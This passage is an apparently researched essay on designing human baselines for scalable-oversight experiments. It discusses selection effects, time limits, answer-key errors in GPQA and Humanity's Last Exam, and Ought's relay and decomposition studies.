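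A cleaner test would give people the right pages and see how well they do. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) uses this design with questions about US Treasury bulletins. Annotators received either the exact pages needed or the whole collection, and the researchers recorded their accuracy and time. The difference between the two conditions measures the difficulty of finding the pages, separately from that of using them. However, the three annotators had helped write questions for the benchmark and knew the documents, so their results are not a good guide to how an ordinary limited worker would perform.

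### The selection effect

Researchers use the same five timed answers to decide whether a question is HARD and to show that timed readers fail on it. This creates a selection effect, the bias that arises when researchers choose items by the same noisy scores they then report.

Suppose every reader has a 50% chance on every question, so that no question is harder than any other. The number of correct answers among five readers then follows the same pattern as five coin tosses:

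| Readers correct, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, out of every 32 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Questions that zero, one or two readers answered correctly count as HARD, and they make up 16 of every 32. On those 16 questions, the readers gave 0 × 1 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 correct answers out of 80, or 31%. New readers would score 50%, because the questions were not actually hard. This return towards the average on a second measurement is called regression to the mean.

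Real questions differ in difficulty, which shrinks the effect. Suppose instead that readers have a 20% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and an 80% chance on the other half. Average accuracy is still 50%, and the rule still marks half of the questions as HARD, but 94% of those come from the harder half. The original readers would score 18.6% on the HARD questions and new readers 23.5%, so selection makes the questions look only about 5 points harder than they are, compared with 19 points in the first case. Either case would produce roughly QuALITY's average timed score of 48.2% and its HARD share of 49.9%, so the size of the effect can't be determined from these totals.

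Other results show that the HARD label reflects more than luck. If it were luck, the HARD questions would be a random half of the dataset, and any new group would do equally well on both halves. But the new untimed readers did 8 points worse on HARD questions, and the best model scored 46.1% on them compared with 55.4% overall. HARD questions are harder on average, but it is unknown how much harder they are for a new timed reader.

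The direct remedy is to give the chosen questions to new readers under the same time limit. Pang and colleagues recruited new untimed readers but not new timed ones. They did publish each timed reader's response for the training and development sets, so a researcher could run a check without recruiting new readers. The researcher could classify the questions with three of the five answers and calculate accuracy from the other two.

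*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) applies this kind of check to a benchmark that compares AI agents with and without added "skills". When agents had succeeded at least 80% of the time without a skill, adding it appeared to lower their success rate by 16.1 points. On trials not used to choose these cases, the loss was 0.5 points and could easily have been zero. In cases chosen because they showed a loss, the average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 on the separate trials, and chance alone was unlikely to explain the remaining loss. An effect found in a group chosen by its scores can therefore be real but much smaller than it first appears.

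*Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a study that planned for this problem. The researchers gave a model eight attempts at each of 10,999 mathematics problems and kept 1,163 with solve rates near one half. They then ran 128 new attempts on each of those problems and used only the new results as the baseline. The average solve rate changed little, from 0.522 to 0.552, because the researchers had chosen problems from the middle of the range, where lucky and unlucky results roughly cancel out. The HARD questions come from one end of the range, so their errors mostly run in one direction.

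Stricter filters can add a second bias. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) uses only questions that most timed readers missed, that every untimed reader answered correctly, and that untimed readers marked as needing more than a sentence or two of the text. The last condition usefully removes many questions that a single quotation would settle. But if each of five untimed readers has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, all five will be right on 59% of the questions. Untimed accuracy on those questions will appear to be 100%, although new untimed readers would score 90%. This adds to the bias from selecting questions that timed readers missed, so the headroom looks larger than it is.

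### The closest thing to a retest

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) came close to retesting these questions in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. In one condition, new readers had 90 seconds to view the article, saw no arguments, and chose between the correct answer and one wrong option. For many questions, at least three of the five original timed readers had picked that wrong option, so the original group had scored at most 40% on those questions. The new readers scored 68.0% when most untimed readers had also found that option the most tempting, and 70.2% when they had not.

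Having fewer options explains only part of the improvement. After correction for guessing, the original readers scored at most 20%, while the new readers scored 36% and 40%. The new readers also had about twice as long with the article. Pilot tests with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds found little difference overall, though the extra time helped most when readers had only the article. Because both the time and the number of options changed, the study can't isolate the selection effect.

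One further result is hard to explain by time or options. The new readers scored lower, at 62.5%, when only the untimed readers had favoured the wrong option than when the timed readers had. Parrish and colleagues had expected the opposite, because their task was so similar to the original timed one, and they report no compelling explanation. Regression to the mean may explain it. Three hurried readers may have chosen the same wrong option partly by luck, whereas a wrong option that most people chose after reading the whole article is probably close to the right answer. In any case, an experimenter can't assume that someone with 90 seconds will fail on a question because most readers with 40 seconds did.

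### Later tests with longer limits

The questions in *LongBench v2* concern much longer documents, with a median of 54,000 words. For each of the 503 questions, one expert reviewer tried to find the answer with search tools and could answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. Reviewers gave that answer on 8% of the questions and got 53.7% right. At 240 words a minute, they could have read 3,600 words in 15 minutes, or 7% of the median document.

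These attempts also served as a filter, because a question went back to its author for revision if a reviewer answered it correctly within three minutes. The effect on the overall score was probably small, since reviewers rejected only 7% of submissions as too easy. Counting those as correct answers would raise the score from 53.7% to about 57%. The filter matters much more for the difficulty groups. Reviewers scored 100% on the 192 Easy questions and 25.1% on the 311 Hard ones, largely because of how the groups were defined. A question counted as Hard only if at least two of three models missed it and the reviewer could not solve it within ten minutes.

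It is also unclear whether the reviewers lacked time. Their median times ranged from 6.1 to 8.9 minutes across the six types of task, well under 15 minutes. They did worst on questions about several documents, with 36% correct, and also spent the least time on them. They received a flat 25 yuan per review, with no bonus for a correct answer, so some may have settled for a guess. Nobody attempted the questions with unlimited time, so there is no full-access score to compare theirs with. The researchers checked 70 answers against the evidence and found 68 fully correct. This shows that the answer key is mostly correct, but not that a patient reader would reach the same answers.

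Two tests from 2026 gave people 30 minutes to answer difficult questions by searching the web. In one of them, *K-BrowseComp*, four native Korean speakers divided up 60 questions, made one attempt at each, and got nine right (15%). The researchers had drawn the 60 questions at random within two groups, without regard to how people did on them, so the selection effect described above does not apply to these scores. But nobody received more time, and the researchers say that the result does not measure what people could do without a limit. GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the same 60 questions, so a question that a person cannot answer in 30 minutes is not necessarily too hard for a limited AI worker.

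*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave each question to three people and discarded it if anyone solved it within 30 minutes, so the human success rate on the surviving questions was zero. If each person had a 20% chance on every question, about half of the questions would survive this filter, and new people would again solve 20% of them. A separate group, told to spend at least two hours before giving up, later solved 31% of the questions. Using new people removed the bias created by the filter, but the time limit also changed, so we can't tell from the 31% how many questions the new group would have solved in half an hour.

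| | Time limit | Score under the limit | Score with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, all questions | 40 seconds with the text | 48.2% | 93.5% (vote of three) |
| *LongBench v2* | 15 minutes, then optional "I don't know" | 53.7% | Not measured |
| *K-BrowseComp* | 30 minutes | 15.0% | Not measured |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | 30 minutes | 0%, by selection | 31% (at least two hours) |

Only QuALITY shows that people from the same pool do well once they have enough time. On LiveBrowseComp, more than two-thirds of attempts failed even under the longer time limit, so the reason to believe the questions have answers is that reviewers traced the evidence for each one.

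### Choosing a time limit

The validation time limit should match the time each worker will have in the experiment. Failing in 40 seconds is little evidence that a reader would fail in five minutes, the limit in some later experiments on the same stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, chose five minutes after a pilot. Three-quarters of the better judges' responses took no more than 101 seconds after the first arguments and no more than 195 seconds once the judges could see the article, a total of about five minutes. This gave most judges enough time for the debate materials, but a generous limit also makes it harder for judges with those materials to outperform readers without them.

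Researchers can also measure how long a task usually takes before they set a time limit, and could then choose a limit well below that. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) collects times from at least three people who solved the task correctly, for most of its search and coding tasks. Excluding failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look quicker than they are, because the people who would have needed longest may never have finished.

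Longer time limits make it harder to control what other help a worker uses. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, people were told to get the best score they could in eight hours. They had access to AI tools, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes may have raised their scores. These scores therefore don't show what a person could do alone in a working day.

A very short time limit may prevent workers from doing even the individual steps of a task. A worker with 40 seconds can read about one paragraph, so they cannot finish a step that requires comparing two long ones. Testing several limits helps researchers find a suitable one, but if scores stay flat as the limit increases, the reason is unclear. The longer limits may still be too short to help, or the task may be hard for reasons other than time.

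It is also useful to report how long people actually spend. In the 90-second study by Parrish and colleagues, readers with only the article took a median of 69 seconds, so most of them stopped before the limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, requires reports to state at least the time allowed and the resources available to human participants. For full credit, a report must also describe the participants' incentives and how long they typically spent on a question. According to the standard, weak incentives or inadequate tools can make a human baseline artificially low, which would exaggerate the risk from an AI model. In a decomposition experiment, the same mistake would exaggerate the benefit of working as a team.

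## Comparing experts with skilled people from other fields

A time limit is a poor way to test the difficulty of questions that require specialist knowledge, so researchers compare people who have the knowledge with capable people who don't. The best-known set of questions tested this way is GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. It contains four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The name is short for "Google-proof" questions and answers, because a web search should not be enough to answer them.

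### How Rein and colleagues tested GPQA

A specialist wrote each question, and two other experts in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could revise the question once, after the first expert's attempt. Three skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access also tried to answer it.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the experts tested each other's questions and that this showed the chemistry questions were very hard for physicists. This comparison is a strength of the design because physicists and chemists probably have similar levels of education and general ability, so a gap between their scores mostly reflects specialist knowledge.

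The dataset cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary, and experts earned nearly $100 an hour on average. A rough budget allows 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each of two experts and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts, for a total of two hours of skilled work per question. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on average, partly out of interest and partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers. Low effort is therefore unlikely to explain their results.

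Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and non-experts 34%, where guessing would give 25%. After correction for guessing, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

### From 65% to 74%

A score of 65% is low for a full-access reference. Patient readers of QuALITY reached 93.5% as a group. When an expert disagrees with the writer of a question, either the question is flawed or the expert has made a mistake, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

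The experts' answers matched the question writers' on 65% of the questions. Rein and colleagues read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the remaining 35%, the expert acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. Counting these cases, nearly 9% of the total, as agreement raises the figure to about 74%.

The other 26% of questions may contain mistakes, but some are probably sound. Even experts in the same subfield know different things, so an expert can get a sound question wrong without seeing why. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any flawed question on which the expert happened to agree with the writer.

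Flawed questions make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is. Suppose all of the remaining 26% are flawed and everyone guesses blindly on them. Experts would then have to answer 79% of the sound questions correctly, and non-experts 37%, to reach the reported totals. The gap on sound questions would be 42 percentage points, compared with 31 on the whole set.

Researchers who use GPQA also have to choose between 65% and 74% as the reference. One expert scores 65% in one attempt, while 74% is an estimate of the share of questions that have an answer experts can agree on. A team of non-experts that scored 50% would have closed 52% of the distance between 34% and 65%, but only 40% of the distance between 34% and 74%.

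### The Diamond subset

Most AI developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question meets the subset's requirement for expert answers if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

For every Diamond question, at least one expert agreed with the writer, but some questions may still be flawed because an expert can pick the writer's answer for the wrong reason or share the writer's misconception. The proportion of sound questions is probably between 74%, the estimate for the complete set, and 100%, which would be correct only if every such agreement were well founded. Rein suspects that false agreement is rare but has not measured it. Writers and experts could measure it by talking through each question together.

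If a question passes only when both experts choose the writer's answer, the share of passing questions that are sound depends heavily on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose again that 26% of the complete set is flawed and that each expert has a 79% chance of answering a sound question correctly. Both experts will then be right on about 62% of the sound questions. If they guess independently on flawed questions, both will pick the writer's answer on only about 6% of them, and 97% of the questions that pass will be sound. If shared misconceptions lead both experts to the writer's answer on half of the flawed questions, only 78% of the questions that pass will be sound.

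Published descriptions often confuse the complete GPQA set with its Diamond subset. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard page, gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on Diamond, although that figure comes from the complete set. LabIndex, a benchmark directory, lists 81.3% for experts on Diamond. If that is right, both experts answered about 63% of the Diamond questions correctly, and one of the two answered each remaining question correctly. New experts would probably score lower, since the original experts' answers determined which questions were included in Diamond.

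### What the gap means for splitting work

GPQA's results are good evidence that non-experts lack knowledge or skill that experts have. They are not evidence that the questions are too large for one person, since an expert allotted about 15 minutes can answer most of them alone.

Dividing a question about quantum physics among ten chemists gives each of them less to do, but it doesn't add to the group's knowledge of physics. Taking a vote wouldn't help much either. Suppose three non-experts each have a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A vote, with ties broken at random, would be right about 37% of the time. At least one of the three would be right on 71% of the questions, but the group would need some way to recognise the correct answer.

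Splitting the task could still help if some worker can obtain the missing knowledge. One GPQA question concerns Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state. An expert who got it wrong said afterwards that a solver could eliminate the options that fail either of two mathematical conditions. Four non-experts could look up the conditions and check one option each. However, somebody would first have to realise that these are the conditions to check, and that may be the knowledge the non-experts lack.

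The non-experts in the original GPQA study could look things up, but they usually failed after more than half an hour of trying. An experimenter using GPQA for factored cognition should therefore check whether non-experts can answer the smaller questions before building a system that depends on those answers. The experimenter could also supply the knowledge as text, as Kenton and colleagues did when they gave a model an article explaining the answer, but the task would then test reading more than expertise.

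### Whether the questions are still Google-proof

The non-experts scored 34% using the web as it was in 2023. Search engines now show AI-written answers alongside their links, and the leading models get nearly all of the Diamond questions right. A non-expert who pastes a question into a search box today may get the correct answer from a model without meaning to use one. If researchers repeated the study with unrestricted web access, they would partly be measuring how well the search engine's AI answers the questions and how readily participants believe it.

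"Google-proof" is still a useful condition, but researchers now have to enforce it. They could give participants a search tool without AI features, block chatbots and record the pages they visit. Testing a second group that is allowed to use AI would show how much of any improvement comes from the models. Without such controls, a score well above 34% would not show that the facts had become easier to find.

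The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, used models to look for searchable questions. They flagged a question if a model answered it correctly with search tools but incorrectly without them, then examined the flagged questions by hand and removed any that were easy to find on the web. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe this procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It can miss a question that the models of the time failed to answer with search tools but a better model could.

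Web access now makes little difference to the best models, even on specialised problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without it, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. Many of the problems rely on formulas from the research literature, so the researchers conclude that the models have memorised much of it. A question that a person can't answer with a search engine can therefore still be easy for a model with no internet connection.

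### Why hard datasets collect wrong answers

A question with a wrong answer key looks extremely hard, because almost everyone is marked wrong on it. Researchers who keep only the questions that people or models miss will therefore keep an unusually large share of the flawed ones.

In an invented example, experts submit 2,000 questions, and 100 of them have wrong keys. Models answer 85% of the sound questions correctly but match a wrong key only 10% of the time. A filter that keeps the questions the models missed has this effect:

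| | Submitted | Missed by the models and kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 1,900 | 285 |
| Questions with wrong keys | 100 | 90 |
| Share with wrong keys | 5% | 24% |

The error rate has risen almost fivefold, even though nobody has introduced a new error. It rises further as models improve, because they answer more of the sound questions, so questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of those that remain.

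GPQA checks that a question is hard by confirming that non-experts miss it, and uses a separate group of experts to confirm that it has an answer they can find. This gives some protection against questions that people miss only because the questions are flawed. A filter that selects questions only because people fail them needs a separate check of the answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE relied on models' failures to establish that its questions were difficult. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for prizes worth $500,000 in total, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for lucky guesses.

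Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees. The pass rate was about 19%, the same as in the invented example. The reviewers checked whether questions were clear and met the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full because many questions were highly specialised.

The organisers then hired students from leading US universities to fully solve samples of 200 questions. Auditors, authors and organisers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After one round of audits and corrections, a second round produced an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%.

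FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, found a higher error rate. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature, and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

HLE's organisers argue that the method of counting explains much of the difference. A review of the biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18% when several experts examined each one, and on 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. In several cases, a reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work and don't appear in the literature.

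This is a reasonable defence of the answer key, but it doesn't make the questions suitable for testing limited workers. If most experts can't confirm an answer without help from its author, most experts working alone would presumably miss it too. The full-access reference would then be low even though the key was right.

The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its Qwen model group. The team checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and its own experts made the final decisions. It accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of questions revised isn't the answer key's error rate, because some of them had faults only in the written explanation.

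One of the wrong answers in the original key concerned speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The key's answer was "less than always", because of small numerical differences between computer operations. The corrected answer is "always", because the question was about the algorithm rather than the hardware.

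Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the questions before and after the corrections. On text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 7.9% to 47.5%. Over all the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the corrected questions make up about 26% of the text-only set. The same calculation gives a similar share for most of the other models.

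Models' scores jumped on the corrected questions partly because of how the team found them. The team flagged questions partly by looking for repeated disagreement between models and the answer key, so the flagged set was bound to include many questions on which models had scored badly. Models also proposed some of the corrections, which could have biased the new answers towards their own, although human experts made the final choice. Even so, errors in the test accounted for much of its apparent difficulty.

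HLE used models to check difficulty, so it doesn't show that a person without the relevant expertise would fail. It also doesn't show much about whether current models would fail. When the benchmark came out, o1 scored 8.0%, partly because contributors had selected questions that o1 missed. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 64.5% with tools, according to the benchmark tracker AI Stats.

Other hard datasets have had similar problems. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. Such errors can leave a ranking intact because they lower every score. An estimate of headroom is less robust because it depends on how far each score is from the highest attainable score.

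Filtering tasks with models can also make a comparison between models unfair. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduces a science benchmark called FrontierScience and discloses that its creators discarded some tasks that OpenAI's own models solved. OpenAI therefore expects the benchmark to be somewhat biased against those models relative to others. In a decomposition experiment, the same bias would make a single model look weaker than it is if that model had been used to filter the tasks.

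### When the model is right and the key is wrong

For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues asked experts for the hardest problems they could supply, but did not reject a problem because a model could solve it. Every answer is a number or a sequence of numbers that would be difficult to guess.

Even without the filter, some of the experts' answers were wrong. The researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as errors, but when they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case. The one problem that remained unsolved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution depends partly on wordplay in the prompt. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers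 accepted more than one answer.

A disagreement between a strong model and the answer key is therefore a good reason to recheck the key. But researchers who recheck only the disagreements will miss any question on which the model and the key share an error. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would show how common such errors are. GPQA has the same gap, because Rein and colleagues could look for admitted mistakes only where an expert and a writer had disagreed.

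TheoPhysEval's problems look better suited to decomposition than GPQA's because many have a natural sequence of steps. One problem is to calculate the Page time (a quantity from research on how black holes release information) for a black-hole model. The solver has to find a paper about a similar model in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, write a program to solve them and interpret the result. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

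But the evidence that a single worker would fail is weak. Chandra and colleagues judge that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less and that experts in neighbouring specialties would take considerably longer. They did not have those neighbouring experts attempt the problems, so there is no measured human score comparable to GPQA's 34%. A decomposition experiment also needs problems that one agent cannot solve alone, and GPT-6 Astra working alone solves all but one.

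### Models now outscore the experts

When GPQA appeared, models scored close to human non-experts. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, and it puts the expert baseline at 70%. By October 2026, the leading models scored about 96% on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 96.4% as the highest score in tests run by Epoch AI. Vals AI, a testing firm, no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the scores no longer distinguish them (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

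| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Any | 25% |
| Non-experts with the web | Complete set | 34% |
| Experts | Complete set | 65% |
| Experts | Diamond | 81.3% |
| Leading models, October 2026 | Diamond | About 96% |

The models' scores are also evidence of how many Diamond questions are sound. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of them, or 16 questions, may be invalid. A model that scores 96.4% misses only seven questions, so if the estimate is right, it matches the answer key on at least nine of those 16. The estimate may be too high, or the model may have seen some of the answers in training. The model may also work out the intended answer despite a mistake in the question, as a physicist could with the Kraus operator question, which contained a wrong term and a wrong formula.

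GPQA therefore still separates human non-experts from experts, but frontier models no longer score below the experts. Researchers can use it in experiments with human workers if they keep AI out of the unassisted baseline. It no longer works for sandwiching with a leading model, because sandwiching needs a model whose ability lies between that of the two groups. Researchers would have to choose a weaker model or accept that the assistant is more capable than the experts who are supposed to judge the result.

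Burnham dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years after its release, and considers that a long time for a benchmark to last. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that GPQA's recipe of text-only, easily graded tasks that human experts can finish within hours but AI can't is now obsolete. Epoch AI proposes giving up at least one of these features, for example by using much longer tasks or problems that no human has solved. Longer tasks are more promising for factored cognition, because splitting the work can make up for a shortage of time more easily than for a shortage of knowledge. With unsolved problems, no group of people could supply the full-access reference.

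## Workers without help in Ought's decomposition experiments

Ought's experiments limited people's time or the text they could see, so Ought could fairly easily have measured what one person could do alone, with and without the limit. But until 2020, it mostly relied on estimates.

### A puzzle chosen by forecast

In 2017 a programmer proposed a game called relay programming. The first player receives a hard puzzle by email, works on it for ten minutes and sends notes and code to a second player, who has never seen the puzzle. The players continue this way until someone finds the answer.

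The example was Problem 62 from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The player has to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes, counting itself. For example, 41,063,625 is the cube of 345, and its digits can be rearranged to form two other cubes.

The proposer chose this puzzle without knowing how to solve it. The proposer expected little progress in ten minutes but a 75% chance of a solution within five hours, judging by the website's difficulty rating. These predictions imply that a suitable task is one that a single worker should fail under the time limit but probably complete without it. The proposer gave an example that doesn't meet the second condition, translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools. This might be impossible in ten-minute pieces,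 but it would also take the proposer a long time without the restriction, so it seemed an unfair test.

A forecast takes little effort, but it is one person's guess about their own ability. To measure that ability, researchers could ask programmers from the relay's pool to work on the puzzle alone for up to five hours, and record who had solved it after ten minutes and who had by the end. These people could not then join a relay on the same puzzle, so the pool would have to be large enough for both groups.

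Public records of a problem's difficulty are a poor substitute for testing workers without help. Project Euler's *Cubic Permutations* (2004), the page for Problem 62, once showed a difficulty rating of 15% and about 35,000 solvers. Cui's *Project Euler* (2010) solves the problem with a short program that takes all the cubes with a given number of digits and looks for five that are rearrangements of each other. The answer has 12 digits, so a program needs to check fewer than 10,000 cubes. A skilled programmer who thought of this method at once might finish in ten minutes, regardless of how well the proposer expected to do.

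In July 2026 Project Euler announced that it was replacing its difficulty ratings, because they had relied heavily on records of the fastest solvers, and cheating and generative AI had made those records unreliable. Each puzzle now comes with the mean completion time of the most skilled solvers, which is a poor guide to how long an ordinary volunteer would need.

A relay with more players is also more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle alone. Before anyone had played, another researcher predicted that the cubes puzzle would never be solved unless one player was an expert who could do it in under ten minutes. The same researcher thought that on an easier puzzle, the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. If each player has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle from scratch in ten minutes, a relay of 20 players has a 64% chance of including at least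 one who does. The fair baseline for that relay is therefore 20 people who each work alone for ten minutes and succeed as a group if any of them finds the answer.

### The 2018 relay

Ought ran the relay in late 2018 with a shared document for notes and an online code editor. The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours in total making 281 attempts on 40 Project Euler problems, and they solved four of the problems.

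The relay produced four solutions in 281 attempts, a rate of 1.4%. The total would have been the same if one attempt in 70 had solved a puzzle outright, without using anyone else's notes. Players did build on each other's work on a puzzle called Prize Strings, and quickly reached the answer in three attempts. But there was no comparison group of people working alone for ten minutes, so we can't tell how many solutions the relay would have produced without handovers.

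The failures are even harder to interpret, because many relays stopped before the players had spent as much time as a single person might have needed. The experimenters thought that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. The average problem received seven attempts, or about 70 minutes of work, including the time each new player spent catching up. Fifteen of the 40 problems received at most four attempts.

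Ought recognised that some players could not have solved these problems even if the work had not been divided, which made it hard to attribute the failures to the handovers. Because 36 of 40 problems went unsolved, the results had a floor effect, and a somewhat better way of splitting the work might have produced similar results.

Strict scoring made this worse. After 13 attempts on A Scoop of Blancmange, the players' answer was off by about one hundred-millionth, and the problem counted as unsolved. A score for partial progress would have distinguished this relay from those that made none.

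The longest relay is the best evidence that splitting a problem among players makes the work less efficient. Forty-one players worked on Pandigital Step Numbers for nearly seven hours in total, more than four times the upper estimate for one person. They made substantial progress, but the final program still had a one-line bug, which was hard to find in ten minutes in such a large program. One player recalled that on other problems, catching up on ten pages of notes could take the full ten minutes. The same player did well when the previous notes described a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

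In 2020 the experimenters wrote that the relay was less efficient than one person working alone, then qualified this with "probably" because they had not made a rigorous comparison and their players were new to the method. They also warned against comparing relay times directly with solo times. Most relays never finished, so they would have needed more time than they used.

### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

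Over the same period, Ought tested a more structured form of decomposition with Mosaic, a web app in which participants break a question into a tree of smaller questions. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the AI safety institute MIRI and similar organisations. Six of them used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants generally had 90 seconds in each workspace, a screen where they worked on one question from the tree.

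Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, or 6 to 24 times as long. If Ought was measuring elapsed time, the total working time was even higher, because several people worked at once. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought the one-hour sessions were too short, and that participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

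The figure of 5 to 10 minutes is for a person working without a time limit. Ought gave no score for people who attempted a whole SAT question alone in 90 seconds, so we can't tell whether the questions were too hard for one worker. Some people would probably have succeeded. On QuALITY, readers answered nearly half of the questions correctly after less than a minute with articles that take about 16 minutes to read, and SAT passages must be much shorter if people finish a question in 5 to 10 minutes. Even if the Mosaic groups had answered every question correctly, some of those answers could have come from one quick participant.

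Ought called these sessions exploratory and said that factored cognition had seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought, later said that the sessions were meant to get feedback on the set-up from people who knew the research, and that the experiments had been changing a lot from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to scale up any of the early versions.

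### From seconds to characters

Ought said it dropped the 90-second limit because it made participants frantic. A character limit also makes it easier to show that a worker needs help. In 90 seconds, a fast reader sees more of a text than a slow one, and a good skimmer may find the one sentence that matters. A worker who receives only 400 characters, or about 70 words, sees nothing else, so researchers can argue that the worker needs help because they lack access to the rest of the text.

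However, the character limit doesn't restrict thinking time. The relay was meant to test whether many short efforts can replace one long one. Success under the character limit wouldn't show this, because a worker could study 70 words for an hour.

The limit also applied to each workspace rather than each person. In an extreme case from 2019, Ought reported a tree that ran for more than two months without answering its main question. It had 42 subquestions, and 22 participants shared its 195 assignments, an average of almost nine each. By then, the rules allowed a judge 650 characters per workspace. Someone who judged nine questions in one tree could have read up to 5,850 characters, enough to cover a short review, although some assignments presumably went to the experts rather than the judges.

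To keep trees small, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. When further splitting could clearly solve a subquestion, an oracle answered it directly, and the ordinary participants worked on the parts where this was less clear. This saves a lot of time, but a success then shows only that the limited workers can do their own steps when an oracle supplies the rest. If the experimenters misjudge which branches are easy, an oracle may do the hardest part of the task without anyone noticing.

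### Judges who could not read the review

In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. For instance, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a request for that list. Ought's reasons were that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, that experts who can already answer a question should be allowed to do so, and that producing answers to interesting questions had required enormous decomposition trees.

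In the album review experiment, the judge with 650 characters could ask up to six questions before choosing between the honest and the deceptive expert. Neither expert could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from.

Stuhlmüller called the readers in these experiments "artificial experts". Ought wanted to study the gap between someone who asks a question and the people who understand the subject, and it could create such a gap by giving a text to some participants and withholding it from others. In one example, the experts had read a long article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. The judge had to decide whether the article implied that the ship could have worked.

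Researchers using this design can easily give some judges the whole article and ask others to choose an answer before hearing from the experts. A judge may already know about Habakkuk, or may guess that a ship made of ice was a bad idea. Stuhlmüller said the two answers look similarly plausible to someone who doesn't know the project. This is probably true for many people, but it is an assumption that an unassisted baseline is meant to test.

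By late 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. Trees often grew too large to finish, so Ought tried a version in which the two experts agreed to explore only one branch and conceded the rest. Stuhlmüller said that finding a suitable set-up had taken about six months, because many possible experiments are "busy work" from which researchers learn nothing about their question.

### Judges who saw only the claim

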